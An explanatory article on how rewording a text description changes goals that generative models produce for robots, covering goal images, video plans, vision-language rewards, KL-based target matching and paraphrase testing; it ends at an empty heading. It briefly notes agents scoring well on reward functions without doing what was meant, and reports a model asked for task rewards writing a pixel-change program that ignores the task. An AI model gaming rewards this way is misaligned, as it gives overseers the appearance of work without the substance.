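# Prompt sensitivity and paraphrase instability in goals generated from text descriptions

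## How a text description becomes a goal

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a generative model to give different outputs when a person words the same request differently. A generative model is a program that has learned from a large body of text, images or video to produce new examples, usually from a written description called the prompt. If a picture is only meant to be looked at, prompt sensitivity is mostly a nuisance, because a user who dislikes the result can reword the prompt. It matters more when the picture serves as a robot's goal, a use of generated pictures and videos that robotics researchers have explored since about 2023. A robot given a different picture works towards a different outcome, even if the user wanted the same thing.

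A person who wants some outcome writes a description of it. A generative model turns the description into a target, which may be a picture, a video, a score or a set of probabilities. An agent, such as a robot, then acts to make the world match the target. The agent's policy is the rule or network that chooses its actions based on what it observes.

Generating a goal from a text description is an indirect way to instruct an agent, used because the direct ways are laborious. The usual one is a reward function, a formula that scores every situation the agent might reach. *RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that writing one takes a skilled expert and that agents often find ways to score well without doing what the expert meant. A photograph of the finished task avoids the formula, but someone has to finish the task first. *Can Pre-Trained Text-to-Image Models Generate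 Visual Goals for Reinforcement Learning?* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) proposed generating the image from a sentence instead.

A kitchen has one mug and one glass on the counter and an empty shelf above them. A person wants the mug on the shelf and the glass left alone, and might type "put the mug on the shelf" or "place the cup on the shelf". In this household "cup" means the mug, so the two sentences ask for the same result. The household's usage matters because many English speakers would also call the glass a cup, and the generator has learned from their usage too. Strictly, a paraphrase is a rewording that preserves everything in the original that someone could check in the outcome: which object moves, where it ends up, and what stays put. If the generator draws the mug on the shelf for one sentence and the glass on the shelf for the other, it has produced different goals for the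 same intention.

### Goal images

A goal image is a generated picture of the finished task, which the policy treats as the state to reach. An early system, DALL-E-Bot, used the image generator DALL-E 2 to create goals for rearranging objects, but Gao and colleagues note that its pictures often disagreed with the real scene. In *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models*, Black, Nakamoto and colleagues (2023) introduced SuSIE, a system that instead edits the robot's own view of the scene. They started from InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a photograph according to a written instruction, because doing a task amounts to editing the scene. They trained it further on captioned clips of people and robots handling objects. Given the current camera frame and a command, the model produces a subgoal, which is a frame from slightly later in the task, such as a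 gripper closing on the mug rather than the mug already on the shelf. A separate policy steers the arm towards that subgoal for a fixed number of steps, then the model generates another from the new camera frame, and the process repeats.

The policy in SuSIE receives only images, never the text command. Black and colleagues count this as a strength because it makes the policy's task easier. It also means that changing "mug" to "cup" can affect the policy only by changing the picture the editor generates. If that picture is wrong, the policy has no text to check it against. Because the editor works from the latest camera frame, an early mistake could also lead to more mistakes. Once the gripper has wrongly picked up the glass, for example, the next edit starts from a scene with the glass in the air.

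Gao and colleagues used goal images differently in their system, LfVoid. For each task, they edited the robot's own starting views into 1,024 pictures of the finished state. They then trained a classifier to tell those pictures from the agent's recent camera images, and its output served as the reward. The target is whatever the classifier picks up as common to the 1,024 pictures, so one odd picture does little harm, but a quirk repeated across many of them does a lot. They argue that images carry more detail and less ambiguity than language. That is true of a finished picture, but the generator has to choose any details the description leaves out, such as where on a shelf a mug stands. For tasks that move an object, LfVoid's user also supplies a box marking the destination, so the destination does not depend on the wording.

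The current descendant of SuSIE is π0.7, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). It is a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions directly. It can also take generated subgoal pictures as input. An image generator with 14 billion parameters produces these pictures from the same instruction that the policy reads. Rewording the instruction can therefore change the robot's behaviour both through the picture and directly through the instruction. In SuSIE, it can do so only through the picture, which makes SuSIE easier to reason about.

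### Video plans

A video plan is a generated clip of the task being done, from which the system works out the actions. *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniPi, which set the pattern for this approach. Its generator takes the first camera frame x₀ and a description c, which together define a probability distribution ρ(· | x₀, c) over sequences of images. UniPi draws one sequence, and a small inverse-dynamics model estimates which action would lead from each frame to the next. In the experiments, UniPi executed the whole list of actions without generating a new plan along the way, so it could not correct a bad one. Du and colleagues tested language by keeping 30% of the instructions out of training. These instructions were new combinations of objects and relations, so they tested whether UniPi copes with new meanings, but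 not whether it treats two wordings of the same meaning alike.

*Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) describes a model that takes one photograph and an instruction and generates a short clip, typically of a human hand doing the task. In the tests, a language model first expanded the instruction. Other software reconstructs the hand in three dimensions, frame by frame, and maps its motion onto a robot's wrist and fingers. Chen and colleagues paired each of their 1.4 million training clips with two to five different captions, some terse and some very detailed, partly to make the model more robust to variations in language.

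Newer systems mix the two forms. In *PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026), a video model turns the instruction into a series of subgoal images, and a planner searches for actions that reach each one. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists poor instruction following and violations of physics among the open problems of video world models. So when two wordings produce different videos, it is quite possible that neither shows what the person asked for.

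### Scores from a vision-language model

A target need not be a picture at all. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, a model with one encoder for text and one for images, which turns both into vectors in the same space. Its training pushes a picture and its caption to point the same way. The reward for a state s is the cosine of the angle between the vector of the description l and the vector of the camera image of s:

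R(s) = CLIP_text(l) · CLIP_image(s) / ( ‖CLIP_text(l)‖ ‖CLIP_image(s)‖ )

Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated robot to kneel using the single sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling". The goal is implicit in that it consists of whichever states score highest. Rewording the sentence changes the text vector, and with it the score of every state. They got better rewards by adding a baseline sentence ("a humanoid robot") and discounting whatever in the image was unrelated to the difference between the two sentences. However, the wording of both sentences can now matter.

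The newest version of the idea adds more language between the instruction and the score. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses one call to a vision-language model to describe what a robot did in a video, without giving that call the task. A second call turns the instruction into an explicit success criterion and scores each moment from 0 to 1 against it. The criterion is also a generated target, written in words. By design, the instruction slightly influences the description too, because a preliminary step uses it to choose which objects to list and how precisely to name them. Whether the instruction says "mug" or "cup" may therefore affect both the description of what happened and the criterion for judging it.

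### Distributions over outcomes

The most general target assigns a probability to every possible outcome. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, call this the target distribution, τ, and treat it as a statement of preferences. For the kitchen, it might assign 0.9 to "mug on the shelf" and 0.1 to "glass on the shelf". The agent's policy π produces its own distribution over outcomes, p_π, and the agent's task is to bring p_π close to τ.

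Closeness needs a measure, and the standard one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For distributions p and q over outcomes x,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) ln [ p(x) / q(x) ]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. If the agent shelves the mug half the time and the glass half the time, then for the target above, KL(p_π ‖ τ) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51, while KL(τ ‖ p_π) ≈ 0.37. Papers name the two orders inconsistently, so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name. Hafner and colleagues call KL(p_π ‖ τ) the reverse divergence, whereas Agarwal, Stone and colleagues (2023), in *f-Policy Gradients*, call it forward.

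The objective is to choose the policy that minimises KL(p_π ‖ τ), which splits into two parts:

KL(p_π ‖ τ) = − E[ln τ(x)] − H(p_π)

The expectation E is over the outcomes the policy produces, and H is the entropy of p_π, which measures how spread out those outcomes are. The agent does well by reaching outcomes that are probable under the target and by not always reaching the same one. The objective of an agent that maximises a reward has no entropy term, so if the mug on the shelf earns 1 and the glass earns 0, the agent shelves the mug every time. An agent that can match the 0.9/0.1 target exactly will shelve the glass one time in ten.

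The two objectives are still closely related. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) links them in the standard way, by making the target proportional to exp(reward). Substituting this target into the formula shows that minimising the divergence means maximising expected reward plus entropy. Rewards of 1 and 0, for example, give target probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. Multiplying both rewards by ten changes nothing for a pure reward maximiser, but it moves the target to nearly 1 and 0. The exact values in a target therefore matter, not just their ranking, which is awkward when a generative model produces them.

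Agarwal and colleagues fit a single goal state into the same scheme by treating it as a distribution with all its probability on one point. With the arguments of the KL divergence in this order, the mismatch is infinite if the agent has any chance of ending up elsewhere, so in practice they replace the zero probabilities with a small positive number.

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, write that the question of where τ should come from has had "hardly any attention" even in active inference. This framework from neuroscience gives agents their goals as preference distributions instead of rewards. They compared four ways of writing down the preferences for one navigation task on a grid, and the choice changed the agents' behaviour even though the final destination was the same. Agents with intermediate goals performed best but learned less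 about how the grid worked.

RLZero goes all the way from a sentence to a policy. Sikchi and colleagues generate a short video from the sentence, replace each frame with the most similar real observation from the agent's stored experience, and compute a policy whose visits to states match the resulting sequence. When the match is measured by KL divergence, they prove a bound that turns it into a reward, which is higher in states that are more common in the generated clip than in the stored experience. The replacement step could reduce or amplify the effect of a rewording. Two slightly different frames may be replaced by the same observation, which removes the difference, or by observations that are further apart than the frames were. Sikchi and colleagues report among their failure cases that the video generator was "sensitive to prompt engineering", which they attribute to its small size.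 They don't quantify this sensitivity, and their main test used one prompt per task, so it compares methods rather than wordings.

### What else can make two targets differ

If the two kitchen sentences produce different pictures, the cause may be the random seed rather than the wording. Most current image and video generators start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the text. The seed is the number that fixes that noise, so a new seed gives a new picture from the same sentence. In the test of Large Video Planner, Chen and colleagues generated four videos for each of 100 prompts. Annotators judged the task complete in 59.3% of the videos, or about 237, and 82 of the prompts had at least one success. If the four videos for each prompt had always agreed, those 82 prompts would have given 328 successes. The 91 failures among them, at most three per prompt, mean that the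 outcome varied on at least 30 prompts, even though the photograph and the sentence stayed the same. Anyone who compares one "mug" video with one "cup" video will often find a difference of this kind and may wrongly attribute it to the wording.

Vagueness is a property of a single description. Ai and colleagues give the example of "open the fridge door", which does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle. Likewise, "put the mug on the shelf" does not specify which end of the shelf, so a picture with the mug at either end is correct. Adding detail can reduce vagueness, but it also adds requirements that were not in the shorter description.

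A rewording that changes the meaning is easy to mistake for a paraphrase. "Put the mug on the left of the shelf" and "put the glass on the shelf" are different requests from "put the mug on the shelf", so the target should change.

Paraphrase sensitivity is the difference in generated goals that remains when two descriptions make the same commitments and chance can't explain the difference. For example, a generator given "put the mug on the shelf" might produce a picture of the shelved mug for 95 seeds out of 100. Given "place the cup on the shelf", it might do so for 70 and show the glass on the shelf for the other 30. Establishing the sensitivity takes both sets of pictures, because a single pair could differ by chance. Sensitivity can also be harmless. If the mug tends to appear at the left end of the shelf when the request says "mug" and at the right end when it says "cup", both targets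 still meet the request.

A system that ignores the text has no prompt sensitivity, so low sensitivity does not prove quality. Memmel and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it that the robot was "unfolding the shirt", and asked for a reward at each moment. The model wrote a short program that scored how much the pixels changed from one frame to the next. For that video, the program returns the same numbers whether the task is described as folding the shirt, unfolding it or putting a mug on a shelf.

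## What a shifted target does to the agent's choice

If "mug" and "cup" yield slightly different target distributions, a robot may act the same way for both words or do something entirely different, depending on how the target changed and what the robot is able to do.

### A reversed decision

In the kitchen, either the mug ends up on the shelf, the glass does, or nothing moves. The robot can choose between two policies. The mug policy always reaches for the mug and fails to pick it up one time in five. The nearest-vessel policy grabs whichever vessel is closest and rarely fails. The table gives the probability of each outcome and the KL divergence from each row to each target, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

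| | Mug on shelf | Glass on shelf | Nothing moved | KL to "mug" target | KL to "cup" target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mug" target | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.24 |
| "Cup" target | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Mug policy | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Nearest-vessel policy | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The robot picks the policy with the smaller divergence, which is the mug policy under the "mug" wording and the nearest-vessel policy under the "cup" wording. The nearest-vessel policy puts the glass on the shelf half the time. The person wanted the same thing in both cases, and both targets make the shelved mug the most probable outcome.

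The mug policy loses because it leaves everything where it was in 20% of attempts, while both targets allow 2%. That excess adds a penalty of 0.20 ln(0.20/0.02) ≈ 0.46 nats under either wording. The penalty for shelving the glass is large enough to outweigh this under the "mug" target, but it is very small under the "cup" target. A much smaller shift would have been enough, since moving 5.5 percentage points from the mug to the glass gives a target of (0.845, 0.135, 0.02), at which the two policies tie. The "mug" target is only about 0.015 nats from that target.

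### The log ratio as a reward

Write p for a policy's outcome distribution and t₁ and t₂ for the two targets. Subtracting one divergence from the other gives

KL(p ‖ t₁) − KL(p ‖ t₂) = Σₓ p(x) ln [ p(x) / t₁(x) ] − Σₓ p(x) ln [ p(x) / t₂(x) ] = Σₓ p(x) ln [ t₂(x) / t₁(x) ]

The ln p(x) terms cancel, so rewording the description has the same effect as giving the agent a reward of ln(t₂/t₁) whenever outcome x occurs. When "mug" is changed to "cup", the reward is −0.41 for the mug, +1.56 for the glass and 0 for nothing moving. The mug policy's expected reward is 0.80 × (−0.41) ≈ −0.32, so its divergence rises from 0.37 to 0.69. The nearest-vessel policy's expected reward is about +0.60, so its divergence falls from 0.65 to 0.05.

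The same identity appears in work on reward training. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) considers an agent that receives a reward but incurs a KL penalty for departing from a reference distribution. Maximising the reward minus the penalty is equivalent to matching a new target, which is the reference reweighted by the exponential of the reward. If the "mug" target is the reference and ln(t₂/t₁) is the reward, the new target is exactly the "cup" target.

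Because the reward is the logarithm of a ratio, the same change in probability affects it more when the probability is small. Raising an outcome's probability from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the reward by 0.02. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0101, also one percentage point, changes the reward by 4.6. The largest effects come from outcomes that are nearly impossible under one wording and merely unlikely under the other.

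Two targets can therefore have a small divergence between them and still score the same policy very differently. Suppose one wording gives the glass a probability of one in a million and another gives it 0.01, with the difference taken from the mug. The targets are only 0.01 nats apart. Pinsker's inequality, which *TMPO* (2026) uses to guarantee diverse outputs when tuning image generators, limits the difference in any outcome's probability to √(KL/2), or 7 percentage points here, but it doesn't limit the ratio. Switching from the first wording to the second lowers the nearest-vessel policy's divergence from the target by 4.6 nats.

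Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of agent formally in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*. Their outcomes are states of the world, and p is the share of time that the policy spends in each. They minimise KL(p ‖ target), which amounts to a reward of ln target(x) − ln p(x). This reward is positive for states the agent visits too rarely and negative for those it visits too often. They suggest that a roboticist might give dangerous states a small target probability whatever the task. A generator's errors do the most harm in those entries, since a rewording that raises a dangerous state's target probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 raises the reward for visiting it by 4.6 nats.

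Small shifts can also add up over time. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rewards the agent with the log-probability that a video model assigns to each new frame. A clip's total log-probability is the sum over its frames, so if a reworded description made every frame of a 100-frame clip 1% less probable, the total would fall by about 1.

### Why the robot's limits matter

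An agent that could produce any distribution would match either target exactly. Its behaviour would then change by as much as the target did, which is 30 percentage points for "mug" and "cup" and about one point in the example with the near-impossible glass. The robot's response is exaggerated because neither kitchen policy can reproduce either target, so the robot has to choose between two imperfect matches. Hafner and colleagues note that when an agent can't reach the target, the solution also depends on which divergence is used.

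The method of Lee and colleagues returns a collection of policies and picks one at random at the start of each attempt. A kitchen robot using this method would follow the nearest-vessel policy in about 25% of attempts under the "mug" wording and about 92% under the "cup" wording. The glass would end up on the shelf in 13% of attempts under "mug" and 46% under "cup". Mixing policies this way removes the tipping point, but the change is still slightly larger than the change in the target.

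### Zeros and the order of the divergence

If the "mug" wording gave the glass a probability of exactly zero, the nearest-vessel policy would have an infinite divergence, and so would a policy that shelved the glass only once in a million attempts. If every available policy had some chance of shelving the glass, all of their divergences would be infinite and the agent couldn't use the target to rank them.

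Agarwal and colleagues clip zeros to a small number ε, which restores a ranking. The size of the penalty then depends on ε, which the engineer chooses independently of the description. For a policy that shelves the glass half the time, the glass term is about 3.1 nats if ε is one in a thousand and 6.6 if it is one in a million. A zero may also be an accident of sampling. If a generator draws the glass 3% of the time, about one in 20 sets of 100 pictures will not include it.

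In RLZero, Sikchi and colleagues prove their bound for a reward equal to the log of the ratio between a state's frequency in the generated clip and its frequency in the stored experience. In their experiments they use the ratio itself, so a state missing from the clip earns zero instead of minus infinity. They report almost identical performance for the two rewards but did not compare them across wordings.

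The discussion so far used KL(policy ‖ target). The opposite order, KL(target ‖ policy), is infinite if the target gives some probability to an outcome that the policy never produces, and it adds nothing for outcomes that have zero probability under the target. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the usual summary for agents that can't match the target exactly. KL(target ‖ policy) typically leads to "mode-covering", where the policy spreads over everything the target includes. KL(policy ‖ target) often leads to "mode-seeking", where the policy concentrates on one likely part of the target and leaves out the rest.

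In the kitchen example, requiring a policy to cover every outcome in the target leads to the wrong choice under both wordings. Both targets give the glass some probability, but the mug policy never shelves it, so its divergence in the reversed order is infinite. The nearest-vessel policy scores 0.46 under "mug" and 0.05 under "cup", so the agent chooses it each time. If the mug policy shelved the glass by mistake once in a thousand attempts, its divergence would be 0.41 under "mug" and 2.04 under "cup", and the choice would again depend on the wording. In the original order, the same error rate changes the mug policy's score by about 0.01.

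Generators are often trained by maximum likelihood and agents by reward. Mollaysa, Paige and Kalousis (2020), in *Goal-directed Generation of Discrete Structures with Conditional Generative Models*, note that both methods minimise a KL divergence between the model and a target built from exponentiated rewards, but in opposite directions. Maximum likelihood uses the covering direction, so a generator trained that way tends to spread its probability over whatever people photograph and call a cup, including glasses. The agent then has to treat that spread as what this particular person wants.

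The Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the f-divergences that Agarwal and colleagues study, avoids the infinities. It compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. Under "mug", it is 0.07 for the mug policy and 0.13 for the other policy. Under "cup", it is 0.18 and 0.01, so the decision still flips. Agarwal and colleagues cover goals concentrated in one place in their theory and experiments, and leave targets with several separate likely outcomes, like the kitchen's, to future work.

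### A single goal image

A target with all its probability on one outcome can only shift completely, as it does when the picture shows the glass instead of the mug. With zeros clipped at 0.001, a picture of the shelved mug gives divergences of 0.88 for the mug policy and 2.94 for the nearest-vessel policy. A picture of the shelved glass gives 6.41 and 2.60 for the same policies.

In this case, the wording changes how often the wrong picture comes up. If the generator draws its pictures from the two kitchen targets, 8 in 100 show the glass when the sentence uses "mug", and 38 in 100 when it uses "cup". Someone who tries each sentence once, with independent seeds, has a 54% chance of seeing a shelved mug both times and concluding that the wording makes no difference.

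Under a point target, taken literally, a near miss also counts as a complete miss. If two pictures show the mug in positions two centimetres apart, they are different points, and their divergence is infinite. One remedy is to spread the goal into a bell curve around the pictured state. Agarwal and colleagues show that matching such a target means maximising an entropy term minus the squared distance to the goal. Moving the goal by two centimetres then changes the reward only slightly for states near it.

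### When a shift is harmless

A shift in the target doesn't change the agent's choice if it only moves probability among outcomes that no available policy can produce. For example, video models sometimes generate impossible scenes, such as a mug floating above a shelf or halfway through it. A robot can't produce either scene, so moving probability from one to the other doesn't affect which policy it chooses.

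A shift is also harmless if it changes every policy's divergence by the same amount. Suppose a rewording puts 10% of the target on the floating mug and scales everything else down by a tenth. Both policies' divergences rise by ln(1/0.9), about 0.11, so their order stays the same.

In other cases, a simple bound limits how much the gap between two policies' divergences can change. The bound is the total variation distance between the policies' outcome distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences) times the difference between the largest and smallest log ratios. In the kitchen, these are 0.50 and 1.96, so the gap can change by up to 0.98. That is more than the mug policy's lead of 0.28 under the "mug" wording, so the choice may flip, and it does. If the bound had been below 0.28, the choice could not have flipped.

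A shifted target can do harm even when both targets satisfy the person, if the robot's reach is limited. Suppose the "mug" wording gives probability 0.80 to the mug ending up at the left end of the shelf and 0.10 to the right end, while the "cup" wording swaps the two. Both wordings give 0.08 to the glass and 0.02 to nothing moving. The person doesn't care which end the mug is at, but the robot's arm only reaches the left. Under "mug", the mug policy beats the nearest-vessel policy, 0.46 to 0.70, where lower is better. Under "cup", it loses, 2.12 to 1.64, because it puts the mug at the improbable left end more often. The robot then shelves the glass because the wordings differ on which end of the shelf to use. Counting both ends as one outcome, "mug on shelf", makes the two targets identical and removes the problem.

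### Are reward functions any safer?

A reward function written from text can also be fragile, and the agent's behaviour can reverse even without a target distribution. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a minimal example in which an agent at position x on a line earns a reward of cx. The agent should go right for any positive c and left for any negative c. Most changes to c don't affect its behaviour, but a tiny change that crosses zero reverses it. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves more generally that if two actions are exactly tied for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can decide which one the agent takes.

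Wording affects rewards in practice. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), the template wrapped around the task description significantly affected the trained agents' actual performance. *reWordBench* (2025) found that reward models used to train language models lose much of their accuracy when inputs are changed in ways that preserve the meaning or the correct ranking, sometimes falling well below chance.

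Other results are more encouraging. Rocamonde and colleagues needed little or no prompt engineering for most of the tasks they tried with CLIP rewards. *ReWiND* (2025) tested a learned robot reward with four instructions per task, such as "close the door" and "shut the door", and found almost no variance in the reward's output. Two competing methods varied just as little but had significantly lower rank correlations, so a reward can be consistent across wordings and still guide an agent poorly.

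A target distribution adds its own difficulties, mostly because of the logarithm. If the robot treated the kitchen probabilities as plain scores and maximised their average, it would choose the mug policy under both wordings, by 0.72 to 0.45 under the first and 0.48 to 0.46 under the second. The log of a probability has no lower limit, so rewording can change it by any amount, whereas a CLIP reward is a cosine between −1 and 1 and can change by at most 2. The probabilities must also sum to 1, so a generator can't make the glass more likely without making something else less likely, while a reward function can raise one score and leave the others unchanged.

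Adding an entropy bonus, the standard remedy for unstable rewards, is also weaker here. Xu proves that the bonus makes the policy change smoothly, with a limit on the change that is proportional to the largest difference between the two rewards. When the reward is the log of a target, that difference is the largest log ratio between the two targets. For a one-step choice with a bonus of weight 1, the total variation distance between the policies is at most half the largest log ratio. This limit is 0.78 for the kitchen targets and 4.6 for the pair in which one wording made the glass nearly impossible. Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so the second limit adds no constraint.

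Building the distribution from scores does not avoid this. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that the relative probability of two outcomes changes exponentially with the difference in their rewards divided by β, the strength of the KL penalty. If a rewording raises one outcome's score by 0.01, its odds relative to the others rise by about 11% when β is 0.1. When β is 0.001, which they give as an example of weak regularisation, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000.

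## Testing whether a description is stable

A small change in a target can reverse a robot's choice, so anyone using a generated goal needs to know how much it depends on the wording. Testing this requires a set of descriptions that mean the same thing, with enough images generated from each to distinguish the effect of wording from chance. It also requires a few descriptions with different meanings, to detect a generator that ignores its text.

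### Writing the paraphrases

Testing starts with a commitment checklist, which lists each fact the description requires of the outcome. For "put the mug on the shelf", the checklist might include that the mug is on the shelf, the glass is still on the counter and nothing new has appeared. *VARI* (Zhu, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a method for training video generators to treat equivalent prompts alike, pairs each video description with such a checklist. It covers objects and counts, attributes, actions and who performs them, spatial relations, the order of events, and any explicit request about camera or style. Anything the description leaves open is left off the checklist and may vary.

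A model may handle one type of rewording but not another. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,092 paraphrases of ten robot instructions, sorted by what changes. For example, "turn on the stove" becomes "switch on the stove" or "turn on the cooktop" when a word changes, and "go to the stove and turn it on" when the sentence structure changes. The indirect requests include the question "Could you turn on the stove?" and the hint "The stove is still off".

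Hints, or indirect requests, are reasonable paraphrases for testing a policy that follows instructions, but they can be unsuitable for testing an image generator. "The mug is still on the counter" may be a request to move the mug, but a generator that treats the sentence as a caption should draw the mug on the counter. Testers should therefore leave hints out unless the generator is supposed to interpret requests.

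Language models can write the candidate rewordings with little effort. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, a study of robot policies, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked one model for ten rewordings at a time. Their prompt told it to keep every object, relation and goal, as well as any vagueness. If the original says only "the bowl", a rewording that specifies which bowl describes a different task.

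### Checking that the meaning survived

A separate model should then check the candidate rewordings. In VARI, a second model compares each one with the original field by field and rejects it if any critical field is uncertain. It can accept "In a grassy field, a dog clears a short wooden fence" for a dog jumping over a low fence, but must reject a version in which the dog goes through the fence. The second model accepted 34,318 of the 50,774 candidates for the training set, or about two thirds.

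A single similarity score is a poor test of whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Li and colleagues filtered paraphrases using both a model judge and a minimum similarity between sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. The judge made 115 of the 118 rejections. It rejected one paraphrase for using "drop" where the original specified careful placement, although the two sentences had a similarity of 0.93.

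People still need to audit the paraphrases that pass the filter, and the results vary widely. In the robot study, one author labelled all 240 paraphrases used in the evaluation runs and judged that 78 (32%) changed the task, although the model judge had passed every one. For VARI, three annotators voted on each pair in a sample and upheld 98 of 100 pairs from the benchmark set and 190 of 200 from the training set. For LIBERO-Para, 15 annotators judged 205 pairs, and a majority accepted 204 of them.

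The standards behind these figures also differ. In the robot study, the author judged whether a robot that did exactly what the original said would also have done exactly what the paraphrase said. This standard is strict, and with one annotator and no recorded reasons, it is hard to know how many of the 78 were really bad. The VARI annotators checked whether the listed visual facts were preserved. In the LIBERO-Para audit, requiring 12 of the 15 annotators to agree lowered the number of accepted pairs from 204 to 183, and the disputed pairs were mostly indirect requests. Sample size matters too, since 98 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 93%.

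Bad paraphrases can exaggerate sensitivity. On one suite of simulated tasks, rewording lowered the success rate of the robot policy OpenVLA by 36.8 percentage points. When Li and colleagues kept only the paraphrases that the author had accepted, the drop was 31.8 points, compared with 55.8 for the rejected ones. The drop was still large without the rejected paraphrases, but a smaller effect might have disappeared.

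An audit should also cover whole groups of paraphrases, since one invalid paraphrase can determine a group's lowest score. In VARI's benchmark, all four rewordings were valid in 97 of 100 sampled groups. In the robot study, the author accepted all three paraphrases for only two of the ten tasks in another suite.

### Is "cup" a paraphrase of "mug"?

The rules in both studies would not allow "cup" to replace "mug" when a glass is also present, because "cup" could mean either one. However, the judge in the robot study is given only the two sentences, so it has no information about a glass on the counter. Kim and colleagues used a better method, asking their annotators to judge each pair for a particular scene. Even so, one of their examples changes "put the bowl on the stove" to "place the container on the cooktop" in a scene with a wine bottle, which is also a container.

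In the kitchen from the earlier examples, "cup" means the mug, so the pair belongs in a test made for that household but not in a test of English in general. The tester can check this by showing people in the household a photograph of the counter and asking them to point to the cup.

It also helps to repeat the comparison with a photograph that has no glass in it. If "mug" and "cup" then produce the same picture, the generator treats a mug as a cup, and the problem is how it chooses between two vessels.

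Whether a paraphrase changes the goal also depends on whether the target is an image or a video. LIBERO-Para includes "Carefully turn on the stove" as a paraphrase, while the judge's rules in the robot study forbid adding any requirement about how gently to act. A picture of the finished state can't show whether the robot was careful, so adding "carefully" doesn't change what a goal image must show, but it may change what a video plan must show, because a video could show how the robot moved.

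### A grid of wordings and seeds

After choosing the paraphrases, the tester generates a target from each wording with each seed. Using the same seeds for every wording makes the comparison fairer. Zhu, Chan and colleagues use five wordings and four seeds per description.

The figures in this example are invented. For each wording and seed, an image editor turns ten kitchen photographs into goal images. Each cell shows the share of those ten goal images that meet the checklist.

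| Wording | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the mug on the shelf" | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| "Set the mug on the shelf" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| "Move the mug onto the shelf" | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| "Pick up the mug and put it on the shelf" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| "Place the cup on the shelf" | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
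| Average | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Seed 3 is bad for every wording, and "cup" is bad under every seed. To separate the two effects, take each cell's difference from the overall average of 0.77, square it and add up the squares. The total is 0.662, and it splits into three parts:

- Wording: 4 × Σ (wording average − 0.77)² = 0.392
- Seed: 5 × Σ (seed average − 0.77)² = 0.202
- Remainder: 0.662 − 0.392 − 0.202 = 0.068

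Wording accounts for 59% of the variation and the seed for 31%. The remaining 10% comes from combinations, such as "cup" with seed 3, that do better or worse than expected from their wording and seed separately.

Some differences between wordings would appear by chance, so the wording part must be compared with the remainder. Dividing each by its degrees of freedom (the number of independent differences it contains) gives 0.392/4 = 0.098 for wording and 0.068/12 ≈ 0.0057 for the remainder, a ratio of about 17. By the standard F-test, chance would produce a ratio this large in fewer than one in a thousand grids. If each wording had used its own seeds, the seed variation would have counted as noise and the ratio would have been about 5.

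Almost all of the effect comes from "cup". Without that row, the ratio falls to 3.0, which chance alone would produce more than one time in twenty. Whether this generator counts as stable therefore depends on whether "cup" is a valid paraphrase in this household, which a statistical test can't determine.

Chance variation differs between descriptions, so a tester can't measure it for one description and reuse the figure for another. For *Generative Uncertainty as a Self-Supervised Signal for Semantic Similarity Learning* (2026), Pallotta, Raoufi and colleagues generated three videos from each of 200 prompts, changing only the seed. Videos of specialised subjects such as surgery and microscopy varied more than videos of everyday subjects. Two other video generators gave similar results.

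Fixing the seed may not remove all the randomness. Li and colleagues took a robot policy with no random step and ran it twice from each of 500 starting states. For 4% of those states, one run succeeded and the other failed. They attribute this to low-precision arithmetic on busy hardware. Running a few cells of the grid twice with the same seed shows whether a generator has the same problem.

Testing more seeds can't make up for testing too few wordings. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), a study of language models' answers to questions about H5N1 bird flu, compares 30 replies to a single prompt, which gives 435 pairs. It then averages the replies to each of five versions of the prompt and compares the averages, which gives only 10 pairs and a noisier estimate. The 95% interval for one of Li and colleagues' paraphrase effects was about 14 points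 wide when they treated the tasks and phrasings as fixed, but about 32 points wide when they allowed for having sampled only ten tasks with a few phrasings each. Zhu, Chan and colleagues saw diminishing gains beyond five wordings, but they had thousands of descriptions, so someone testing a single description would do well to use more than five.

### Measures based on pass rates

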